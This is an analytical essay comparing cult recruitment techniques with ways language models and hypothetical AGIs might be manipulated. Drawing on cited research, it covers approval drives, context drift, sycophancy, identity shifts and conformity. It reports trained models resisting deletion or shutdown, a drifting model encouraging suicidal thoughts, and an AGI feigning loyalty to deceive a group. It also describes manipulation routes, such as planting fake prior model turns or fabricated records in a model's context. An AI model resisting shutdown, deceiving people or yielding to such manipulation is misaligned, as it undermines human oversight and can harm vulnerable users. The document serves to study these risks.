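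Baumeister and Leary collected some findings that point the same way. Strangers who received electric shocks together liked each other more than strangers who did not, although the effect was statistically significant only among firstborn children. Veterans whose units had been through heavy combat and lost comrades kept up their friendships longest. In both cases, however, the danger came from outside the relationship. Stein's argument requires people to cling to the person who hurts them. The nearest evidence for that is people's reluctance to leave violent partners, which has competing explanations.

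Bowlby thought that an adult's tie to a religious group centres on a personal attachment to its leader and derives from the child's tie to its mother. Baumeister and Leary think instead that the need to belong can attach to almost anyone. If members need only some group of caring people, they should be able to leave fairly easily once they know another such group well, but if they have a fearful bond with one particular leader, new friends will help less until the fear subsides.

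Stein's mechanism would apply to an artificial reasoner only if the system had something like fear and tended to respond to it by moving closer to a protector. A wish to be liked would not be enough, because a system that only enjoyed approval would find a cruel leader unpleasant and would have good reason to leave.

### Byrnes's approval reward

Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 2*, suggests that the wish to be liked might consist of a drive in the brain that he calls "approval reward". This drive would make us feel good when somebody who matters to us feels good about us or what we are doing, and bad when they feel bad about it. Imagining such a reaction would produce a fainter version of the same effect, even when the other person is absent. He argues that this one drive produces several kinds of behaviour that look quite different.

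The simplest result of wanting approval is that people seek credit and avoid blame. If I help a friend, the friend associates me with their pleasure, and I find that rewarding. This can make people want to help, but it can also lead them to sugar-coat bad news, hide problems and jostle for credit. A second result is that people seek status, because someone whom most people like gets warm reactions everywhere. A third is that they follow the norms of those they like or look up to, whom Byrnes calls their "friends and idols". A 13-year-old therefore adopts the customs of 17-year-olds and ignores those of 40-year-olds. Depending on the group, the same desire could lead people to be honest, wear baggy jeans or sell flowers for the group's messiah.

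Pride comes from imagined approval. Byrnes suspects that many people think about how they would look to others thousands of times a day, usually without noticing, and get a small reward each time. When someone important to him compliments one of his essays, he gets a strong urge to reread it, and he now thinks he is half imagining that person enjoying each paragraph. A recruit who has come to admire a leader could feel rewarded by the leader's imagined approval in the same way, even while alone in the street at midnight with a bucket of flowers.

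The drive also gives people a reason to punish those who break the rules, since this shows their friends that they support the rules. One reader objected that approval could sustain such punishment but not start it, because at first nobody would know that punishing dishonesty makes a person look honest. Byrnes agreed that another cause was necessary and suggested that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, for instance because a sister's preference for sushi means they can't have pizza. Onlookers learn that anger at an act usually means dislike of it, and people can then show loyalty by getting angry at the disloyal. If that is right, members of a cult will police one another without orders from a leader.

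Byrnes now rejects the idea that status itself could be an innate goal, though he once wrote of a separate "drive to feel liked / admired". He argues that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, so the concept of status is an unlabeled pattern of connections that differs from one brain to the next, and genes cannot locate it to attach a reward. They could more plausibly build a circuit that responds to simple signs, such as another person's attention and pleasure. People would then learn to seek status because it reliably brings those signs.

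Byrnes admits that the two theories predict nearly the same behaviour. If I bring Zoe good news, under one theory I do it because I want her to think more highly of me in future, and under the other her happiness at that moment is already my reward. The theories differ most over people who defend a principle even though they expect everyone around them to despise them for it. The pursuit of status can't easily explain this, but pride can.

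The theory is still speculative. Byrnes acknowledges that scientists have not yet identified the neurons he thinks mark another person as friend or enemy, and his views keep changing. In June 2026 he added a note to an older essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading and directing readers to his newer work.

If Byrnes is broadly right, his theory explains a good deal about how cults use affection. The drive for approval is strongest towards people we see as friends and as important to us. Disapproval may not hurt if we ignore the other person, avoid really engaging with them, see them as an enemy, think them unimportant or wrongly believe they are pleased with us. A group that teaches recruits to see their parents as agents of Satan and outsiders as crazy is creating two of these conditions. It does not even need to give an order, because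 disapproval is unpleasant and people look for ways to stop feeling it. Byrnes remarks that someone whose friends dislike their interests may drift away and find new friends who admire them.

### How strong the drive must be

Whether an agent joins a group can depend on the strength of its drive for approval, as a toy example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that by joining, an agent loses 3 units of task reward, because the group takes time away from its work, and gains 5 units of approval. Its reward function multiplies approval by a weight w. Joining therefore changes its total reward by 5w − 3, so it joins only if w is more than 0.6. A controlled AGI has no approval drive, so its w is 0 and it would lose 3 units by joining.

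The same numbers can represent the three stages of love-bombing. In the first, the agent receives the group's affection without giving anything up. In the second, it must give up 3 units to receive that affection but can leave without penalty. In the third, an agent that leaves receives disapproval as strong as the approval it had before.

| Stage | Going along brings | Refusing or leaving brings | The agent goes along if |
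|---|---|---|---|
| Affection given freely | 5w | 0 | w is above 0 |
| Affection made conditional | 5w − 3 | 0 | w is above 0.6 |
| Affection threatened | 5w − 3 | −5w | w is above 0.3 |

An agent with a w of 0.5 enjoys the free dinners. It would refuse full membership if the group stated its full demands at the start, because joining would leave it half a unit worse off. But if the demands increase only after it has joined, and the group shuns anyone who leaves, it will stay, because it would lose 0.5 by staying and 2.5 by leaving. A group can therefore use threats to keep members it could never have recruited through affection if it had been honest about its demands. These members may stay even though the group makes them worse off than they were before they met it.

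If an agent has outside friends whose approval is worth 4 units and who would stop speaking to it if it joined, joining must bring more than the 4w it would lose. The agent then joins only if w is above 3, five times the original threshold. This explains why cults look for lonely recruits and cut the others off from their friends.

The model is crude because it holds w fixed and adds up rewards as if the agent could foresee them all, while a brain-like system would learn their values through experience. Affection would not raise w, which is part of the reward function, but it can change whose approval counts and how much approval the agent could lose.

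A social-instinct AGI might have any value of w, depending on its builders. It might also have an approval drive without the other human social drives. Byrnes thinks that loneliness, love and the drive to think about and interact with other people probably depend on separate brain circuits, and he sees little use for them in making AGI safe. A system built to his preferences could be swayed by flattery but untroubled by solitude, so isolating it from its friends might have no effect beyond removing their praise.

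The weight on social reward has no obvious meaning for a language model during a conversation, because the model receives no reward then. But developers often train such models on people's ratings of their answers, so approval has shaped their behavior and may lead them to flatter or defer. Conformity tests can measure how far a language model conforms to a group's answers, but a model can conform without caring whether the group includes it.

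### The case for giving an AGI social drives

The toy example seems to recommend setting w to 0, but human-like social drives are also one of the main proposals for making AGI safe. An AGI with no concern for people could treat them as obstacles. Byrnes therefore considers giving it sympathy reward, which makes the happiness of others rewarding, but he thinks sympathy alone could lead it to strap everybody to a table with a heroin drip. Approval reward, the drive that love-bombing works on, would counter this, because an agent that cares what people think of its actions has a reason to respect what they want.

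Part of Byrnes's answer is pride. An agent with approval reward doesn't have to please the people around it, because it can also be motivated by how it would look to someone it admires. People try to live up to Jesus or even to a cartoon character, and a recruiter can't make such a figure withdraw its approval. Byrnes uses himself as an example. The thought of being caught in a lie troubles him, even if the other person would hardly mind. Yet when he is confident that he is right, it scarcely bothers him to disagree in public with someone who will think less of him for it. He takes this as a sign that his honesty depends more on his self-image than on a fear of disapproval. One man's introspection is weak evidence, but many people have kept to unpopular principles even when they suffered greatly for it.

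How well pride protects someone against a cult depends on where the pride came from. Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob could become a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may admire people who love wine and take up their enthusiasm to be like them. Or he may love the taste first, then come to admire others who share it and feel proud to be one of them. A cult uses the first route. Once the recruit admires the leader, the leader decides what is worth being proud of, and pride then keeps the recruit committed to the group's principles even when everyone outside scorns them. The second route is harder for a recruiter to exploit because it starts with something the person already liked.

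Byrnes prefers the second route for AGI, for a different reason. An AGI that learned honesty by pleasing an admired person would probably learn to seem honest, because that earns approval. He would rather start from an innate dislike of confusion and hope that it grows into pride in understanding things and telling others the truth. Such an AGI would also be a difficult cult member, since it would keep pointing out flaws in the doctrine. But he calls the whole arrangement convoluted. He has strong concerns that approval reward will not work on AGI at all, although he has no proof that it must fail. His "value drift dilemma" also raises the question of whether such a system's values should keep changing.

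One of Byrnes's reasons is that approval may keep people decent mainly because they have similar amounts of power and can catch one another misbehaving. A far more powerful AGI that wanted admiration could manipulate people into adoring it. Byrnes sees a milder form of this among humans. Powerful people choose their own company, and approval reward makes them enjoy flatterers. Their subordinates want the approval of someone so important, so even the frank ones are drawn towards flattery. Byrnes feels this pull himself when he meets famous people he admires. A very powerful AGI with a strong approval drive might similarly end up with a cult around it, a danger the usual analogy leaves out because it treats the AGI as the recruit.

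Builders could adjust the drive in ways that affect recruiters differently. Byrnes suggests that they might set the friend-or-enemy signal permanently to "friend", so that the AGI would never enjoy anyone's suffering. A recruiter would then lose one of a cult's best tools, because he couldn't cancel the effect of outsiders' disapproval by teaching the AGI to see them as enemies. But the AGI would treat the recruiter as a friend from the start. Builders could also restrict the drive to the approval of a few chosen people. Praise from strangers would then have no effect, and a recruiter would have to impersonate those people or win them over first.

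### Exclusion without loneliness

An agent with a w of 0 would not miss anybody, but it could still lose something by being excluded. Baumeister and Leary suggest that evolution gave people a need to belong partly because a lone individual is at a severe disadvantage when a group wants the same food or territory. That disadvantage doesn't depend on feelings, and an intelligent agent could work it out. If several companies' AI systems share data, computing power or warnings about attacks, a system they shut out will do its job less well.

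In the toy example, suppose that the group's data are worth 4 units to a controlled AGI. Joining still costs 3, so the AGI now gains 1 by paying. If the group raises its price to 3.5, the AGI will still pay. It may look much like a devoted member, because it attends, contributes and obeys the group to avoid expulsion. Byrnes notes that an ideal planner could get every selfish benefit of approval reward by acting as if it had the drive whenever that was useful. He similarly explains that sociopaths, in whom he thinks the drive is weak or absent, readily appeal for pity because the tactic works and doesn't embarrass them. A controlled AGI's obedience to a group would therefore be poor evidence that the group had captured it, and the AGI might be deceiving the group.

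The two kinds of dependence end differently. If another supplier offers the controlled AGI the same data for 1 unit, switching raises its net gain from 0.5 to 3 and it has no reason to stay, whereas a human member who finds better lectures elsewhere still risks losing friends by leaving. Developers can weaken this leverage by giving a system several sources of whatever it needs. That is much easier than finding a lonely person a second family, but it works only if the sources are independent. A group that controls the only source decides which data the AGI receives, and can keep demanding more in return until the AGI does better without the data.

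## Exhaustion, commitment and identity

Cults also exhaust people. Hassan, for example, slept little and worked long days. Exhaustion weakens the judgement recruits need to assess the group's offer. This effect does not depend on a social drive, so exhaustion could help a cult capture someone who cares little for company.

### What a sleepless night does

Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, tested whether tired people are more likely to admit to something they have not done. The 88 participants were Michigan State University students who visited the laboratory three times. On the first visit they worked at computers and read a warning that pressing the Escape key could destroy study data, while a member of staff watched to discourage them from pressing it. About a week later they returned in the evening. Half slept for eight hours in laboratory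 bedrooms and half stayed awake all night under supervision. In the morning each student read a statement about their time in the laboratory that included the false claim that they had pressed the Escape key on their first visit. The researchers asked them to type their name under the statement to confirm its accuracy.

Eight of the 44 rested students signed (18 percent), compared with 22 of the 44 who had stayed awake (50 percent), an odds ratio of 4.5. Students who refused saw the statement again immediately, and after this second request the totals rose to 39 percent of the rested group and 68 percent of the sleep-deprived group. Asking twice was effective even on rested students, since a quarter of those who had first refused signed the second time.

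Low mood does not seem to explain the result, because students who signed were in much the same mood as those who did not. Sleepiness was a good predictor of signing. Sleep loss also had a larger effect on students who had earlier given quick, wrong answers to trick questions, such as the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Frenda and colleagues suggest that tired people are worse at foreseeing consequences, controlling impulses and resisting suggestion.

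Signing shows only compliance, whereas a cult wants its members to believe. None of the students made up a detailed account of how they had pressed the key, and they did not know what signing would lead to. *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory* (Lo, Chong and colleagues, 2016) comes closer to measuring belief. Its participants saw something, received misleading information about it, and later took a memory test. Sleep-deprived participants were more likely than rested ones to include the false details in their answers. Some of them had gone a whole night without sleep, but others had spent only five hours in bed on each of seven nights, a schedule familiar to many cult members.

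Outside the laboratory, exhaustion usually occurs alongside other pressures. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, a review of the legal research, reports that the interrogations that led to proven false confessions lasted 16 hours on average. Questioning that long tires suspects, but it also frightens them and exposes them to the accusation many times.

An AI system has no body to tire, but an operator might still be able to make it judge as hastily as an exhausted person. Many systems reach better answers when they can reason at length first, so limiting their computing time could leave them with an intuitive but wrong answer, such as that the ball costs ten cents in the bat-and-ball problem. Nobody knows whether a brain-like AGI would also need pauses to consolidate what it had learned, but if it did, an operator could withhold them.

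### Beliefs that shift as a conversation grows

A language model produces each word from its context, which is the conversation so far and any documents and instructions it has received. As the context grows, the model's answers can change. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task, and then asked again. In some trials, two models debated for ten rounds or one tried to persuade the other. In others, a model read long texts by political and historical figures, or researched them online. The table shows how often the models' stated beliefs changed, in percent.

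| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

The first two columns cover moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety questions, while the last two cover political opinions, so they allow only a rough comparison between talking and reading. Grok 4 shifted most after reading, at 27.2 percent, although nobody was trying to persuade it.

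The models' actions changed too. When Geng and colleagues gave the models tasks in which choosing a particular tool implied a position, GPT-5 changed its choice after a debate in about 41 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 40 percent, more often than it changed its stated belief. Stated beliefs changed mostly in the first few rounds of persuasion, but actions kept changing as the conversation lengthened. A developer who checked only a model's stated beliefs could therefore miss some of the change.

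It's hard to say how much of this is a fault. A reasoner that never changed its answer after ten rounds of argument would be a poor one. Some of the movement may have been towards caution, because on the safety questions one model was willing to answer and the other refused, and Claude's refusals tended to persuade its partner that a request was harmful. The reading trials are more worrying. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to each political question, the models' answers did not consistently shift less. The models seem to have picked up the general outlook of a text as well as its arguments, as a recruit who spends weeks reading a group's books may do.

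Some models give in too quickly for tiredness to be a good description. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports five-turn conversations with a simulated user who held a firm opinion. In 44 percent of them, the model's first verdict differed from the user's and its last one matched. The rate was higher when the user asked for the model's opinion directly (51 percent) than when the user approached the matter indirectly (36 percent), but only because the indirect approach often won concessions in the first turn, which left little room for movement after that.

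Length alone does have some effect. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, even call it fatigue. A language model distributes a fixed amount of attention over the text in its context, so every added word competes with the original instructions. Suppose the instructions take up 200 word-pieces and the model attends to everything equally. After another 200 word-pieces the instructions get half of its attention, and after another 1,800 they get a tenth. Real models do not attend equally, but Marwah and colleagues found the same tendency in nine small ones. They combine three warning signs into an index that runs from 0 to 1:

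Fatigue = 0.40A + 0.35E + 0.25D

Here A is the loss of attention to the prompt, E is how far the model's uncertainty about its next word is outside a healthy range, and D is how far its internal state has drifted from where it started. Each is scaled from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the weights on theoretical grounds. The index predicted repetitive text and falling accuracy well, but the models had 1 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

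A recruiter does not necessarily benefit when a model drifts from its instructions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports from earlier work that this drift can occur within eight rounds of conversation, and that models tend to stop following restrictions a user has set and return to their default behaviour. If the recruiter set the instructions, a long conversation may undo their effect.

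In much larger models, the content of a long session seems to matter more than its length. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) interrupted copies of real programming sessions, some with thousands of steps, to ask questions such as what the model's favourite programming language was. At the start of a session, a typical coding assistant says that it has no preferences. Deep into the session, it may answer "Python" and explain why. The researchers also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely the answers kept to an assistant's usual manner, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after the real session than after the filler.

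Most of this drift appeared early and did not build up. A single reminder of about 78 tokens returned nearly all the models to their usual manner, though it seems to have worked as a general reset, since repeating the instructions worked just as well. The size of the effect is uncertain. One model's average gap across all 57 sessions was only 0.165, and scores from five AI judges differed even on whether the average had gone up or down.

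Long contexts therefore resemble fatigue in that a model may accept late in a session what it would have rejected at the start. The cause is different, because sleep loss impairs a recruit even if nobody speaks to him all night, while the filler text did not produce the drift that Ding and colleagues measured. Tired people also get worse at most things, but the models in *ContextEcho* chose the details of their next action more accurately when the session concerned the task at hand, because it contained information they needed. A recruit has to sleep to recover, whereas an operator can reset a model by deleting the conversation. Deleting it would not reset a brain-like AGI, which would already have learned from the conversation.

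### Why small acts lead to large ones

Groups that raise their demands gradually also rely on what members have already done. Two psychological theories explain why doing a small favour should make a person more likely to do a larger one. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance is that people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and may change their beliefs to relieve it. In Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives Festinger's example of smokers who learn that smoking is dangerous. They could stop, but they are more likely to find fault with the evidence or to think of a 90-year-old grandmother who smokes all day. A member who has given away his savings can likewise feel better by deciding that the group deserved them.

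Self-perception theory, which began as a rival explanation, holds that people often work out what they think by looking at what they do. They need not feel any discomfort. A woman who has handed out a group's leaflets and has no clear opinion of it may conclude that she must be fairly sympathetic. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, psychologists came to accept that each theory explains different cases. Self-perception applies when people's attitudes are vague, and dissonance applies when their actions plainly contradict their beliefs. If so, a recruit may first infer from the favours he does that he likes the group, and later make sacrifices so much at odds with his old beliefs that he has to revise them.

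Self-perception can be written as a simple inference. Suppose the woman with the leaflets starts out thinking it equally likely that she does and does not support the cause. She believes she would have agreed to help with a probability of 0.9 if she supported it and 0.6 if she did not. Having agreed, she should now put the probability that she supports it at

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

If she treats each favour as fresh evidence, the probability is about 0.77 after three such favours. If the group had ordered her to help, and she thought anyone would obey, the two probabilities would be equal and she would learn nothing from helping. People who believe they chose freely should therefore change their minds more.

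If she makes a mistake, it is underestimating how hard it was to refuse. If almost anyone would have said yes to such a friendly request, the true probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.9, and three favours should have raised her estimate only to 0.54. A group does best when it applies strong pressure that its recruits barely notice. These numbers are invented, but they show that small steps could work on an agent that feels nothing, provided it learns about itself from its own behaviour and misjudges the pressure it was under.

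### GPT-4o and the Putin essays

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried a standard human experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the human version, researchers lead people to write an essay against their own opinion and then measure whether the opinion has changed. Lehr and colleagues had the model write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 on a statistical topic for comparison. They then told it that the next task was unrelated, and asked it to ignore the essay and rate Putin as a leader using its broad knowledge. Its ratings were about one standard deviation higher after a favourable essay than after a neutral one, and about one standard deviation lower after a hostile one.

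A second experiment, with 900 trials, varied whether GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. In half of the trials, the researchers told it that it could freely choose which kind of essay to write, but that they already had plenty of one kind and the other would be more useful. In the other half, they told it which kind to write. The average ratings, in standard deviations, were as follows.

| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
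|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Neutral | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Apparent choice made the shift about a third larger in each direction, measured from the neutral essay. Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays to check whether GPT-4o had merely written better ones when it could choose. Controlling for essay quality did not noticeably reduce the effect. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self, since in people this effect of choice depends on seeing an action as one's own.

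The table also supports a simpler explanation than dissonance. About three quarters of the shift appeared even when the model was given no choice, a condition in which dissonance theory predicts little change in people. The researchers suggest that much of this comes from having the essay in the context, because a model that continues a favourable text tends to stay favourable.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) tested that idea in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first experiment, but in some trials the user supplied the essay instead of the model writing it. The ratings moved toward the essay's position either way, even when the researchers put the whole exchange into a single message. A person might also be swayed by someone else's essay, but they would have no inconsistency of their own to resolve.

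This is strong evidence that most of the effect does not require a self. It does not explain why offering a choice strengthens the effect, because Cummins and colleagues repeated only the experiment without that comparison. They point out that small changes of wording often alter a model's answers for no humanlike reason. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, who ran the original experiments, answer that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. Training on human writing could produce such mimicry, because people in that writing who say they chose to defend something usually go on defending it. A model can learn and repeat this pattern without any discomfort. Both experiments also used only one model and one politician, so they cannot show how general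 the effect is.

Even without the discomfort of dissonance, a language model still tends to stay consistent with earlier text. This tendency is easier to exploit than dissonance in one respect, because a cult has to persuade a recruit to take the early steps, such as handing out leaflets, while someone who controls a model's context can write those steps himself, label them as the model's own words and open with a much later request. The influence is also weaker in another respect, since deleting the text should remove it, whereas a cult cannot delete a member's memory of having given it his house.

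A brain-like AGI would remember its actions, but whether it felt anything like dissonance would depend on its reward function. Byrnes suggests an innate dislike of confusion, which he hopes would make an AGI honest. This dislike could also lead it to make excuses, because an agent that finds contradictions unpleasant can get rid of them by justifying its behaviour, as the smoker does, instead of correcting it. Even without this dislike, an AGI could draw the wrong conclusion from its own behaviour. But it might have an exact record of who asked it for what, and a careful reasoner with that record would be less likely than the woman with the leaflets to mistake pressure for conviction.

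### What "I" refers to

Groups also change who their members think they are. A new name marks the convert as a new person, and through confession he learns to see his old self as a failure. This changes what he counts as a loss. Once Hassan had learned to call his mother and father his "physical" parents, breaking with them no longer meant losing his real family.

People start with a body and a life story that keep their identity stable, but when a language model writes "I", the word could refer to its weights (the file of numbers that training produced), the process running at that moment, the character it plays, or a whole family of models. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas et al., 2026) examines how models deal with this ambiguity. According to a summary of its findings in the essay *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, models do choose between such identities, but the choice is unstable. Talking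 about an unrelated topic with a user who holds a particular theory of what the model is can be enough to change it. The change also affects the model's behaviour, including decisions that matter for safety. A cult needs weeks of lectures and a ceremony to produce a similar change, although a model's new identity may last no longer than the conversation.

Training can make such a change permanent. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five identities. The dialogues stated only what "I" meant and when it would cease to exist, and contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements. In one set, "I" meant the model's weights and would end when no copy of them existed. In the others, "I" meant the running process, the model family, the model's goal or its preferences.

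The researchers then described a proposal to end one of these things, with no effect on the quality of the model's work, and asked whether the model would approve. Models that identified with their weights refused to let them be deleted 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. Models that identified with the running process refused to let it be ended 52 points more often. The models did not become more protective in general, and those that identified with their family were 17 to 35 points less likely to object to other changes.

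Identifying with something larger also made some models more willing to be replaced. Untrained models approved a plan to shut the model down and give its work to an identical copy in 47 percent of their answers, while models that identified with their goal approved it in 95 percent. A leader who wants followers to sacrifice themselves for a cause would welcome this, but the same models became only 8 percentage points more likely to refuse a change to the goal itself. These are answers to hypothetical situations, and a model might not act on the option it picks in a questionnaire.

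A model can drift from its ordinary identity during a conversation, even if nobody retrains it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their internal activity. In that activity, the characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the helpful assistant that developers train models to be. By measuring this resemblance, the researchers could track a model's drift out of its usual role. Programming and other practical tasks kept it close to the assistant, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature drew it away. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts in a simulated user in distress. It stopped doing so when the researchers kept its internal activity within the normal range.

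Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to the assistant character. The finding about programming need not contradict *ContextEcho*, because Ding and colleagues interrupted the programming to ask personal questions, and a model can keep to its role while it writes code and still answer those questions differently. The conversations that caused the most drift also have something in common with recruitment, which often consists of long, intimate talks about who somebody really is.

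The analogy fits confession less well because, as far as anyone knows, a model that admits a fault feels no guilt that a leader could relieve. But the admission stays in its context and may influence what follows, as the Putin essays did. A model without stored memories also cannot check an accusation about an earlier conversation. The students in the Escape key experiment could at least try to remember what they had done, and half of the tired ones refused to sign.

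### Self-image in a brain-like AGI

A brain-like AGI would almost certainly have a concept of itself, because it could hardly plan without predicting what it would do and what would happen to the computers it runs on. But other people could steer it through its self-image only if it also cared how it appeared to itself, and if they could change either what it believed about itself or whose standards it judged itself by.

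A social-instinct AGI with approval reward could meet these conditions through pride. If a leader it admires tells it that it used to be a mere tool and is now the guardian of a great truth, it has a reason to live up to the new name. The name would have little effect if the AGI did not admire the leader. The AGI's builders could make it harder to win over by giving it a long and accurate history of its own conduct, which a recruiter would have to explain away before disowning it.

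A controlled AGI would get nothing out of being a guardian, but a false belief about what it is might still be enough to change what it does. If it is working on a better solar cell and somebody convinces it that an identical system elsewhere has taken over the project, it may see no reason to continue and may hand over its data. It has then made a reasonable decision based on a false statement about itself, without being flattered or given a new purpose. The most useful protection is a way to check such statements against records that the person making them cannot alter.

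## Group pressure among AI systems

A false statement is harder to resist when everyone in the room repeats it. Newcomers at a cult's workshop hear the same doctrine from everyone they meet and begin to wonder whether so many people can be wrong. They may also want the group to like them. Nobody has shown that any AI system has a need to belong, but language models often give in to groups, and several research teams tried to find out why in 2026.

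The experiments in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) follow one that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1951. As the paper describes it, Asch put a participant in a room with seven to nine people who were secretly working for him, and told the participant that they were all taking a vision test. Each person said aloud which of three lines matched a target line in length. The task was easy, but on some trials Asch's helpers, who answered first, all named the same wrong line. Participants went along with them on about 32 percent of those trials. When a single helper gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5 percent.

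### Two reasons to agree with a group

Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard pointed out in 1955 that people may yield to a group for different reasons. In informational conformity, they think others may know better. In normative conformity, they want the group to accept them or want to avoid a quarrel. Only normative conformity requires something like a social drive. People who yield for information may change their minds, while people who only want to fit in may say one thing in public and go on believing another.

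Informational conformity can be sensible. Suppose one of Asch's participants thinks line A is right, but believes that other people pick the right line 90 percent of the time and each of the two wrong lines 5 percent of the time. Another person is then 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as likely to name line B if B is right as if A is right. If seven people name B independently, the ratio is 18⁷, or more than 600 million, which outweighs almost anyone's confidence in their own eyes. But if six of the seven repeat the first, the ratio is only 18. The participant therefore has to know how many independent opinions there are. In a cult there may be only one, because all the members learned the doctrine from the same leader.

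### Pressure without a speaker

Conformity experiments on language models usually tell the model that other people have given a certain answer. The model could then change its answer because of the group or because of the repetition. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated these two influences. They asked six freely available models questions from seven datasets, showed each model six lines asserting the same wrong answer, and asked again, varying only the supposed source of the lines. The wrong answer was the model's original second choice.

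| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers it gave up (%) |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7 |
| The wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5 |
| The wrong answer, from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4 |
| The wrong answer, from named people who sounded fairly sure | 66.8 |
| The wrong answer, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4 |

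The models gave up two thirds of their correct answers when there was no group to fit in with. Adding ordinary people did not increase the rate, and adding experts increased it by only 13 percentage points. Hu and Qu conclude that most of the effect is informational.

The models yielded about as often to a wrong answer in what the prompt called a corrupted log (67.7 percent) as to one in the unsigned lines, and a retrieved reference swayed them as much as the expert panel did. A model might give in to the unsigned lines because it takes them as the opinion of the user who sent them, but whether a text looks like evidence seems to matter more than whether it expresses a person's opinion.

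Some of this influence may not even be informational. In a separate test on two of the models, Hu and Qu introduced the same six lines as an unrelated random string. The models still changed 52 percent of their correct answers, although a careful reasoner would have ignored the string. Some of the effect may simply come from a model's tendency to stay consistent with whatever is in its context, as with the essays about Putin.

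In another test on the same two models, one unsigned line overturned 91.6 percent of correct answers, compared with 51.3 percent for one named speaker and 62.7 percent for six differently named speakers. Someone can therefore mislead such a model without using a group. Larger models may evaluate their sources better than these, which had only 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. But in the one family that Hu and Qu tested at three sizes, the larger models were more susceptible.

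### Public votes and group colours

A wish to fit in could still add to the effect of repetition. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* by asking models a question with no right answer, whether a meeting of 20 people should display a banana or an apple in the room. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that some of the others preferred the other fruit. They also told it either that everybody would see its vote or that the ballot was secret. Each model voted 120 times under each condition.

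Other people's opinions are equally informative whether the ballot is secret or public, so a model that used them only as information should have voted the same way in both cases. Four of the six models followed the others more often when the vote was public. Five did so more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in their performance review. GPT-5.1 hardly changed its votes when the ballot was public but conformed much more when the review was mentioned. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not conform under any condition.

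These results count against a purely informational explanation, but they do not show that the models wanted acceptance. The review, the colleagues and the fruit were all invented, and the prompt reads like the start of a story about an employee who privately disagrees with colleagues and whose boss will hear about it. In human writing, such employees often go along with their colleagues. A model that has learned to continue such writing could cast the same vote without caring about the outcome.

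Bito and colleagues also compared how the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, changed when a sentence made the ballot public and when a sentence made the model's colleagues better informed. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions, which the researchers take as a sign that the two kinds of conformity work differently inside the model. But two sentences with different meanings should affect a model differently anyway, so this is weak evidence of two motives.

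Whatever its cause, the tendency can be abused. When the prompt included a record of earlier meetings in which a large majority had backed one speaker, four of the six models became more likely to follow that speaker. Three of them also became more likely to follow a stranger wearing the same colour shirt as the speaker, although one model became less likely to. Anyone who can write the record can therefore make some models more likely to follow a speaker who has never persuaded anybody.

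People also care which group is pressing them. In a 1990 study that Soffer and colleagues cite, participants adopted an obviously wrong answer 58 percent of the time when it came from their own group and 8 percent when it came from another group. Soffer and colleagues ran a similar test on 12 freely available models, using nine tasks that each had a single correct answer. Each model saw the answers of seven others, who all made the same mistake. Without group labels, the models adopted the mistake 13.3 percent of the time.

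| How the prompt divided the participants | Mistake came from the model's own group (%) | Mistake came from the other group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI systems and humans | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4 | 6.9 |

The models did conform more to other AI systems. Conformity rose significantly above 13.3 percent when the majority was labelled as AI systems, but did not change significantly when it was labelled as human. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to humans may protect humans from the distrust that other outsiders meet. The models may also have treated the unlabelled participants as human, in which case the label added no information.

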